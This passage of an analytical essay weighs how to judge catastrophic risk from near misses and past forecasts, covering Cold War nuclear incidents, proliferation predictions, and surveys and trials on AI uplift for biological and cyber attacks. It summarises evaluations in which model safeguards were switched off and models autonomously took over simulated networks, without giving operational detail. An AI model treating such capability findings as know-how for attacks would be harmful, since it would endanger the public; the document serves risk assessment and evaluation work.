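The Strategist's article describes the same disagreement among strategists. Some told its author that the near misses showed governments can manage crises safely, which he compares to taking comfort from two clicks in Russian roulette. The comparison is right if the player already knows how many bullets are in the gun, but otherwise the clicks are evidence of how many there are. If the cylinder is spun before each pull, two clicks are 25 times as likely with one bullet in six chambers as with five. The disagreement about the Cold War is largely about how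 likely each crisis was to end in disaster.

Better data, such as the number of safeguards that failed in each incident, could help settle the question. Suppose a bomb has four independent safety devices. If each fails in 1 per cent of accidents, the chance that exactly three fail in a given accident is about 4 in a million. If each fails half the time, the chance is 25 per cent. An accident that leaves only one device working is therefore strong evidence that the devices are poor, while one in which all four work is evidence that they are good. Both accidents end without an explosion, so they would look the same in a list of near misses that records only the outcome.

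Researchers also need to know how many alarms there were, including those that operators dismissed within minutes. One serious scare in ten alarms would be far more worrying than one in ten thousand. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used public information about early-warning systems to model how American or Russian leaders might mistake a false alarm for an attack. But the public record is incomplete. Phillips thought his list contained only a fraction of the American mishaps, and the Petrov incident and the Able Archer scare became public after he compiled it.

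An experiment could help show whether other officers would have made the same decision as Petrov. Military trainers could give many officers the same warning in a realistic simulation. If nearly all of them called it a false alarm, Petrov would look like part of a working system, but if half passed it on as real, his presence that night would look like luck. It also matters whether organizations fix what goes wrong. In 1980 a faulty computer chip twice produced false warnings of a missile attack on the United States.

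Even complete data would cover only the conditions that occurred. According to Lundgren, from about 1976 the superpowers were under pressure to launch their missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's could land. He estimates that a crisis like the Cuban one would have had a 37 per cent chance of causing nuclear war in that period, compared with 14 per cent in 1962. No such crisis happened between 1976 and the end of the Cold War, so the absence of nuclear war does not show how such a crisis would have ended under that pressure.

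Near misses in terrorism need the same care. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed even though the police missed them, so the failures are evidence of how hard the weapons were to make, not of how well policing works. When an undercover agent stops a plot at the planning stage, the arrest is evidence about the police, but nobody finds out whether the plotters could have made the weapon.

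## Earlier warnings and reassurances, and how they turned out

Scientists, presidents and official commissions have been predicting catastrophes, or ruling them out, since before the first atomic bomb, and the dates many of them gave have passed. Pinker thinks past warnings have been wrong so often that new ones deserve little weight, and in 2017 he bet money on that view.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

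Rees first wrote about the dangers of biotechnology in 2002, and found that some colleagues who knew the subject better were more worried than he was. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, he predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties from a single event within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. Pinker took the other side for $400, with the winnings going to charity, as Rees recounts in their joint article.

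Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. In a passage quoted by the science writer Ridley, Rees worried about terrorist groups but also about "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who write computer viruses. He thought governments would enforce rules on biotechnology about as well as they enforce drug laws. He also warned of "bioerror", meaning an accident as harmful as an attack.

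Pinker first argued that people overestimate the chance of a disaster they can easily imagine, and that they reward gloomy predictions because they tend to see pessimists as serious and optimists as naive. He then appealed to the base rate, since no such event had ever happened, and to the small number of people who both want senseless destruction and are able to engineer a germ. He also thought complex plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, betrayal or surveillance.

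Covid-19 then killed more than a million people in the second half of 2020. Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus came from a laboratory. In January 2021 the two men put off settling the bet, and in 2022 they agreed on a test. Ridley reports that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that Covid-19 more likely than not began with a laboratory leak.

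Fewer than two public health agencies had made the claim by the start of 2025. A Metaculus forecasting question with the same test, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as "No" that January. Pinker won under the rule the two men had agreed. In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) explained that the original terms had been too vague to settle the bet, and accepted that winning would not resolve the scientific question.

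The settlement is very weak evidence about where the virus came from. The list included China's public health agency and one British agency that no longer existed, and Ridley predicted that bureaucratic inertia would decide the matter. Shortly before the deadline, Pinker, who won the bet, told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60 per cent, so he thought the loser's prediction had probably come true.

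Experts and governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory leak more likely, but with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had reanalysed existing intelligence rather than found new evidence, and that it still considered both a leak and a natural origin plausible. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin. WHO (2025) announced that a panel of 27 experts thought the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals, although China had not shared early genetic sequences or details of laboratory safety. Twenty-three of the panel's members wrote in *COVID's origins* that nobody could be certain without more data.

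In 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, won $250,000 in a much larger bet because a new poll of superforecasters still favoured a natural origin, at about the same rate as two years earlier. He admits in *Open Thread 446* that he was betting at least as much on people not changing their minds as on the evidence.

Proof of a lab leak would not refute Pinker's point about the small number of potential attackers, because that point applied only to the "bioterror" half of the bet.

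Pinker also made his bet late, at the start of 2017. If there had been an even chance of such an event over the 18 years from 2003 to 2020, with the risk spread evenly, it would have been about 3.8 per cent a year, or 14 per cent over the last four years. Pinker would then have had an 86 per cent chance of winning, even though Rees's fears had been reasonable.

### Countries that never built the bomb

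Forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons are easier to score. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed those made by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War, and found that they were persistently inaccurate and that most were too pessimistic. The forecasts below appear in an article by the nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud in the magazine Asterisk, except for Kennedy's 1960 remark, which he made in a televised debate with Richard Nixon.

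| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1949 | A Soviet bomb most likely by mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest | The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 |
| John F. Kennedy, 1960 | 10 to 20 countries with a "nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 | Five had tested a bomb |
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, early 1963 | Perhaps eight new nuclear states by 1973 | Two of the eight by then, and two more later |
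| Kennedy, March 1963 | Perhaps 15 to 25 states with military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s | About seven by the end of the decade |
| CIA, for 1966 to 1976 | Only one more country could cross the threshold | Israel and India both did |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries with the potential and the incentive | Three more countries have built the bomb since |

Kennedy's first forecast looks more accurate if "nuclear capacity" meant the ability to make a bomb. Robichaud writes that this ability was spreading quickly at the time, and that about two dozen countries now keep some of it in reserve. McNamara's list was also more accurate than its reputation suggests. Of the countries it named, China, Israel, India and South Africa built nuclear weapons, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not.

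The main error was to assume that countries would build the bomb once they could. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" after gaining the physical ability. Like the argument from past safety, this relied on past experience, but it led to alarm. The argument failed because Healey had only a few cases, all great powers, and the next countries to gain the ability had different reasons and different allies.

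The CIA went from one country to ten after a single Indian nuclear test in 1974. Some increase made sense because India had shown that a country outside both Cold War alliances could carry out a nuclear test, but one test was not much evidence about what ten other governments would do.

### The attack expected by 2013

In December 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress concluded in its report, *World at Risk*, that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless countries acted decisively and urgently. The commission thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one.

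Nothing like the forecast attack took place, but the forecast's wording leaves room for argument. In April 2013 somebody mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama and a senator, and toxin weapons count as weapons of mass destruction under American law. Nobody was hurt, and it would be a stretch to count the letters as a success for the forecast. Stating a death toll, as Rees's bet did, would have prevented this ambiguity.

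### Reassurances that failed

Rutherford had a sensible reason to call atomic power "moonshine" in 1933. Physicists could break up atoms by firing particles at them, but nearly all the particles missed, so the process took far more energy than it released. He mistakenly treated a limit on the methods he knew as a limit on what was possible. Szilard's chain reaction avoided that limit by letting each split atom trigger others, and physicists had a working reactor by the end of 1942.

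In the spring of 1945, Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, told Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". The Trinity test succeeded that July. Leahy knew only about chemical explosives, which work on a different principle from a nuclear bomb.

American intelligence made a milder mistake in 1949 when it estimated how soon the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one within months, before the earliest date in the estimate.

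These examples do not prove that reassurances are usually wrong. People remember Rutherford and Leahy because they were so badly wrong, and soon forget reassurances that hold up. The physicists who said the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere were right, and as far as anyone can tell, so were those who said the RHIC collider was safe.

### Are people who warn usually wrong?

Critics of such warnings argue that people have feared almost every important invention and almost none of the disasters they predicted have happened, so the next prediction will probably fail too. Pinker's examples of failed predictions include nuclear war between the superpowers, weekly terrorist attacks on the scale of September 11, and chaos on 1 January 2000 from the "Y2K bug", a fault in how computers stored dates.

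Several rulers tried to restrict coffee, including Charles II of England, who ordered coffee houses closed in 1675 because he thought they bred sedition. Coffee turned out to be fine, and sceptics of AI risk sometimes argue that AI may be too. This example shows only that some alarms are false. Alexander replies that people have also worried about things that did happen, and asks how anyone knows that AI is more like coffee than like those.

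A longer list of false alarms is stronger evidence only if the examples are chosen fairly, because arguing only from inventions that turned out to be safe is circular. The essay *AI risk and survivorship bias* makes this objection to the investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who have both compared fears about AI with earlier fears about technology.

A fairer test would choose the warnings before looking at the outcomes, for instance by taking every technology that a medical association warned about in a given decade. The list would then include leaded petrol, which public health doctors correctly warned in the 1920s would poison people. A sceptic could object that lead is a poor comparison for a weapon because it did its damage slowly. Restricting the list to closer comparisons would leave very few cases, but most of the cases in a broader list would have little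 to do with mass destruction.

Even if a fair count showed that most warnings were wrong, that would not justify ignoring them. Suppose that 2 of every 100 new technologies are truly dangerous, and that worried people warn about both of these and about 48 of the 98 harmless ones. Their warnings are wrong 96 per cent of the time. But a technology they warn about has a 4 per cent chance of being dangerous, twice the average, and the technologies they don't warn about are all harmless. The warnings would be useless only if people warned about harmless technologies at the same rate as dangerous ones.

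Whether a 4 per cent risk justifies action depends on how bad the outcome would be and how burdensome prevention would be. Most people would evacuate a building, but not demolish it, because of a fire alarm that was right one time in 25. Pinker's argument is therefore stronger against drastic remedies, such as constant surveillance of everyone, than against better laboratory security.

### Warnings that may have prevented disaster

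A warning can also turn out false because people acted on it. Nuclear proliferation is the most plausible case. When many more countries seemed likely to build nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. After India's test, exporters agreed on which nuclear equipment needed safeguards. The superpowers also pressed their allies not to build their own bombs and offered them protection in return. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) also gives much of the credit to treaties, American security commitments and penalties such as sanctions, but doubts that their success will last.

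If that is right, the small number of nuclear states does not show that Kennedy worried needlessly, or that the number would stay small if alliances weakened or governments stopped enforcing the rules.

When a predicted disaster does not happen, anyone can say that the warning prevented it, and that claim could excuse any false alarm. To support the claim, we need evidence that the danger existed and that people then acted on the warning. Ideally, we could also compare the results with those in places where people did little.

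| | Nuclear proliferation | The attack expected by 2013 | Y2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people act? | Yes, with a treaty, export controls and security guarantees | Partly, but in 2010 the commission gave the government an F for its readiness to respond to a biological attack | Yes, programmers checked and repaired software around the world |
| Was there a real danger? | Yes, about a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued the bomb from the 1950s onwards | No plot close to success has become public | Yes, programmers found real faults |
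| What happened where people did less? | Of six countries that stayed outside the treaty and had active programmes, four built the bomb | No clear comparison | Countries that prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures |

The nuclear case is the strongest, though the comparison in its last row exaggerates the treaty's effect. Countries that wanted the bomb had a reason not to sign, so they would have been more likely to build one even without the treaty. Individual cases are better evidence, because we know what the country had and what made it stop. Inspectors found and destroyed a secret weapons programme in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in return for economic help and security assistance.

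Robichaud thinks that most countries weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. Policy could still have mattered by changing those costs, but some governments may never have wanted the bomb much. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and officials have long shared one view of nuclear history, the "proliferation paradigm", which shapes how they see the past and the future. Someone who assumes that countries naturally want the bomb will see each country without one as a success for prevention. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that prevention stopped some countries and that Kennedy's advisers overestimated how many needed stopping.

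The claim that preventive action averted an attack is a weak defence of the 2013 forecast. The commission had predicted an attack unless urgent action was taken, which was good practice because others could check the condition. A year later its own report card found serious failures to act, and there was still no attack. Police and intelligence work may have stopped something, but it can't be used as evidence for the defence while it remains secret.

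The Y2K warnings were partly right. Repairs fixed real faults, but if the most alarming forecasts had been accurate, the countries that prepared least should have suffered much more than they did. Those countries may have benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, which weakens the comparison.

### Judging a forecast by one outcome

When a forecast event does not happen, that can be weak evidence against the forecast, though people often treat it as a refutation. Someone who gives an event a 30 per cent chance also gives a 70 per cent chance that it will not happen. If another forecaster had said 3 per cent, and the event did not happen, the outcome would favour the second forecaster by only about 1.4 to 1 (0.97 ÷ 0.70).

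A series of forecasts is much more informative than a single one. If ten unrelated events each had a 30 per cent chance, the chance that none would happen would be less than 3 per cent. If none did happen, the evidence would favour a forecaster who said 3 per cent each time over one who said 30 per cent by 26 to 1. The 2008 commission put the chance at more than half, so its single failure counts against it more than a failed 30 per cent forecast would. But if we read "more likely than not" as 55 per cent, the absence of an attack through 2013 favours a rival forecast of 5 per cent by only about 2 to 1.

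Yusuf found that the great majority of classified and academic studies from 1949 to 1964 treated the further spread of the bomb as inevitable. Most of them made Healey's assumption, which turned out to be wrong, so their errors were not independent. Together, these studies are closer to one failed forecast than to many separate ones.

Many old warnings are too vague to score. Kennedy said in 1963 that 15 to 25 states "might" have nuclear capabilities, and "might" could mean a 10 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by requiring a number and a date. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025, and both did much better than members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

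## Forecasts of AI-assisted attacks

As far as anyone knows, nobody has used AI to cause an epidemic, so forecasters have no cases to count. They start from that absence, or from smaller past events, then judge how much AI changes the odds. Much of their disagreement is about uplift, meaning how much an AI model increases a person's ability to do harm.

### Asking what would change the odds

The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 survey covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year. The institute also asked both groups how their estimates for 2028 would change if AI passed various tests. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting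 laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

We won't soon learn which figure is right by waiting, because it would take about 250 years without such an epidemic to favour the lower one by 20 to 1.

Most of the experts expected AI to pass the tests between 2030 and 2040. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the team by April 2025.

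o3's result does not necessarily mean that the experts' estimate is now 1.5 per cent. People who think a test is years beyond current AI will probably imagine that a model able to pass it would also be much more useful in other ways. If a model passes early without those other abilities, the result means less than they expected. A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute fits this explanation. Some months after o3's result, it asked 77 people how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028, and the median answer was still 0.3 per cent. However, these were not the same respondents, and some may not have known about o3.

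In the first survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, and at 0.4 per cent if two safeguards were also in place. AI companies would have to keep their models closed and stop users from getting round the safety limits, and the law would have to make DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. By this estimate, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The first would be hard to achieve, because several developers release models that anyone can download and modify.

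### Where past cases enter a model

Righetti breaks the risk into parts instead of asking for one overall judgement. His model covers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people, with no organization or state directing them, that cause an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. Aum Shinrikyo would be too large to count. The model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = people with the education and money × share who could make a virus × share who could carry out the rest of the plan × share who would try in a given year × chance that the attack becomes an epidemic × deaths if it does

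He puts the chance of such an epidemic with today's tools at 0.15 per cent a year, or about one every 670 years. His 90 per cent range runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent.

The absence of any such epidemic is not an input to the model. Past cases enter as evidence about the separate factors.

| What the model needs to know | Evidence from the past | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| How long would-be attackers persist | Bomb plots and earlier biological plots | Of those who work at it for a month, about 8% would keep going for a year |
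| Whether they could carry out the plan | 48 recorded attempts by individuals to obtain biological weapons | 10 of them succeeded |
| How many would try | Attempts to get unconventional weapons, and assassination attempts | Well under one person in a million each year |
| How many would die | Natural pandemics | About 2.5 million if the attack becomes an epidemic |

Breaking the risk down this way yields more information from the record than counting catastrophes does. Plots that killed nobody can still show how long people persist or how often they get caught. But Righetti notes that the databases probably miss many failures, because successes are easier to see. He also uses rather distant comparisons, including bank heists and New Year's resolutions.

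The share of people who could make a virus was the factor with the weakest evidence. Righetti knew of no public experiment at the time on how well non-experts do in a laboratory, and the experts he surveyed gave answers that differed by several orders of magnitude. He settled on about 20 per cent for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 1 per cent for science and engineering graduates.

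He then supposes that AI enables another 10 in every 100 of those graduates to make a virus, and also helps with planning. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, to 1.0 per cent, because most of the newcomers are non-specialists, who he thinks are less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower figures, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

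All these ranges are wide. Righetti's 90 per cent range with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, and its lower end equals his central estimate without AI. The model is more useful for showing which facts would change the estimate than for producing one.

The risk depends partly on how quickly AI could help a beginner. By the experts' figures, 63 per cent of the science graduates who succeeded would have spent at least a year trying, though few would persist that long. To raise the risk a lot, AI would have to make success possible for the many who give up after a few months.

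### What 153 novices achieved

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large experiment on this question, a trial of 153 novices that ran from June to August 2025. The participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Each worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their only training covered safety and how to use AI. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

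Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The 95 per cent range for AI's effect runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. If the rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, the top of the range is about 17 per cent. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but it doesn't quite rule out a rise of ten percentage points, the increase in Righetti's scenario. The comparison is rough because his scenario allows three months and uses a different test.

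Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Partial progress is more informative because there was more of it to measure. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members completed each of 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how sparse the main results were, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Together, the results suggest that the models helped a little.

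During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Who predicted the result

The 77 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) had also predicted the outcome of the trial before the results were announced. The table gives median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

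| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters made the most accurate forecasts, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, who knew the work best. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, but there were so few of them that their larger error may be partly due to chance. Even the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate.

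Three months later, 65 of the respondents, now knowing the results, gave new estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, although the institute's summary says that most forecasters revised slightly downwards. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

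A small change was reasonable because the survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which don't depend on what novices can do, and because the trial tested only one of the barriers to deliberate attacks. Respondents also considered a hypothetical future trial in which novices succeeded five times as often with AI (25 per cent) as without it (5 per cent). Their estimate of the risk similarly rose by much less than the success rate, roughly doubling to 0.7 per cent.

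The change was also small compared with the disagreement among respondents. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. The range narrowed in the second round, after respondents had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so some of the agreement may have come from respondents following the group rather than the evidence.

### How long the result stays useful

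The trial is in effect a short safety record for the AI models of mid-2025. It is weak evidence that current models are safe, just as a patient's tolerating one dose of a drug is weak evidence that a higher dose is safe. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes in an article for the evaluation group METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He recommends running such trials about every six months, but this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

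Some of the trial's findings should last longer. Specialists had disagreed widely about how many beginners could do this work with only the internet, and the trial measured about 7 per cent. Better AI models won't change that figure, though better laboratory equipment might.

Whether the finding about AI still holds depends on why the models helped so little. Better models could fix wrong advice, but better written advice may not make much difference if the problem was tacit knowledge. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the reason in the participants' notebooks and conversations. They looked closely at one task in which participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer, before doing the work by hand.

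In the original analysis, only 12 of the 56 people in the AI group who requested the right materials completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate among those who could have succeeded was up to 41 per cent, not 21 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

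This is good evidence that bad advice caused some of the failures. Hands-on skill may also have mattered, because 17 of the 29 people with the right approach still failed. Nobody knows how many of those who used the wrong materials would have succeeded with the right ones. The reanalysis mainly shows that the 2025 result is a poor guide to what people could do with the models of late 2026.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes two earlier laboratory experiments in its comparison of studies, but they had only eight and ten participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the summer 2025 trial for its evidence about novices in the laboratory.

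AI helps much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, and those with AI were about four times as accurate. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so people who learn to use them well might gain more. The September review suggests that people with some university training in biology may also benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

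Small studies can also be falsely reassuring. The developer Reflection tested whether its Beam model helped novices write a plan more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift". It also says that the study was small, that one participant's result was an outlier and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. A study like that could easily miss a real effect, so the conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

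### Computer networks

AI has improved much faster at breaking into computers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can take them over. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over its hardest network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

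The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended. But the network had strong security controls, and the institute had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The pace of progress surprised the institute, Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

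Twelve successes out of 12 mean that the model's success rate under those conditions is probably above 78 per cent, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The older model's failures did not predict this. Even 100 failures in a row would have put an upper bound of about 3 per cent on that model's success rate, but no bound on its successor's.

Progress may be faster here partly because the model can do the whole job itself. It can try something, see at once whether it worked and try again, at little cost. In biology, somebody has to do the physical work, and an experiment can take days to give a result, so biological uplift may not jump in the same way. But the network test shows how quickly a model can go from never succeeding to always succeeding when a task has no physical step.

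Causing mass death would also take much more than breaking into a network. Criminals and spies break into networks constantly, and no known cyberattack has killed even a thousand people. The result is strong evidence that more people will soon be able to break into well-defended networks, but it doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now.

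### When developers decide to act

Some AI developers set thresholds in advance and add safeguards when a model reaches one, so that they don't have to wait for an attack to learn that a model is dangerous. Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one.

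The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden change in advance. Experience with computer networks supports his doubt, since the institute that designed the hardest network did not expect models to beat it so soon. A test can also take too long to give enough warning. The novice trial took eight weeks to run and about six more months to publish, but a company may have only days between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it.

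Righetti proposes building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop and get better with use. This seems right for models that a company runs on its own computers, where it can tighten the safeguards later. The approach offers less protection once people have downloaded a model, because the developer can't take it back.

Comparing each model only with those already available, as the Beam study did, is a sensible way to measure what one release adds, but it creates another problem because it misses how small additions build up. If each of ten successive models made an attack 10 per cent more likely than the last, every release would look minor, but together they would make an attack about 2.6 times as likely.

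Thresholds also need a link to actual harm. Righetti calculates that the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year in his AI scenario are equivalent to about $100 billion in damage, the level OpenAI's safety framework defines as severe harm. By this standard, a company should act even though an epidemic would remain very unlikely in any given year. The figure is only as reliable as the model's inputs, but critics can identify which input they reject.

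### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Invention can happen quickly, but in their view both the benefits and the risks come mainly from use.

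Electric power was widespread for nearly forty years before it raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They warn that tests measure usefulness poorly because the abilities that are easiest to test are often not the ones that matter most in a job. For instance, GPT-4's high score on the American bar exam was little evidence that it could practise law.

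Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters often rely too much on exam-like milestones, because these are easier to define and score than real effects. In the novice trial, for example, models that beat expert virologists at troubleshooting questions gave beginners little help in the laboratory. The same criticism applies to the 2025 survey, where experts raised their estimate fivefold because of a written test.

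But some of the obstacles to adoption they describe don't apply to attackers. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because regulators require evidence and mistakes can harm patients, but terrorists don't need a regulator's approval. The spread of electricity depended on thousands of factories changing how they worked, whereas a catastrophe might need only one early user. Slow adoption across the economy is therefore weak evidence that the most dangerous use will also come slowly.

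Other obstacles do apply, including the need for hands-on skill and the difficulty of learning in secret. Unreliable AI advice is also an obstacle, though newer models already give more reliable advice. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main protection against catastrophic risks, and doubt that drastic restrictions on AI would help. For epidemics, resilience would include faster detection and better protective equipment, which would also help against a natural disease or a laboratory leak.
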